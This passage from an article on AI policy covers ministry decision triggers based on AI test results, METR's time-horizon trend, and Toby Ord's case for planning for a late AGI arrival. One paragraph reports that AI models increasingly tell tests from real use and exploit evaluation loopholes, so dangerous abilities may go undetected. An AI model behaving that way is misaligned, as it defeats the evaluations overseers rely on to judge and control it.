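| AI passes only one of the two | 20% | Keeps the team and stops any retraining it has started |
| AI fails both tests | 4% | Closes the team |

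The two failures act as a third trigger, at which the ministry should stop spending. Even if AI passes both tests, the earlier measure that prevents only 1.5 isn't worth buying, because 60% is below its 67% threshold.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests provide independent evidence. If a single advance would allow an AI system to pass both, the second result should change the estimate less. The ministry should also recalculate what each measure would prevent, since a retraining programme that starts in 2029 has less time to help workers.

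A trigger must leave enough time to respond. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A ministry that needs a year to prepare for AI with an 800-hour horizon should therefore start when the horizon reaches 100 hours. It should also appoint the judges and approve the money in advance, or it will probably repeat the same argument when the results arrive.

Triggers can also fail to activate. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. A company that would face new rules after a high score might also prefer a low one. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary, and companies can usually change them when they become inconvenient.

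### Preparing for a late arrival

If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, it has an 80% chance of arriving later or never. Ord thinks that governments and the wider public should do more to prepare for an early arrival, because that is when the world would be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students.

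Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the expected value of writing a book by only about 20%. He also points to Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage charitable giving and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. Its growth shows how much a long project can achieve, though a single example can't show how often such projects succeed.

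If AGI arrives late, the world will be different by then. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next, other companies may lead AI development, and China may have built a strong chip industry of its own. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans tailored to today's politics and companies, and to be more open to ideas that wouldn't work yet. He also argues for doing some work now, because fewer people work on AI safety and governance today than probably will later.

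A student choosing a five-year degree can do the calculation Ord did for a book. Suppose the degree would be worthless if AGI arrived before the student finished. If the probability of that is 20%, the degree keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise be worth more than 1.25 times as much as the best quick alternative. At the invented forecaster's 50%, it would have to be worth more than twice as much.
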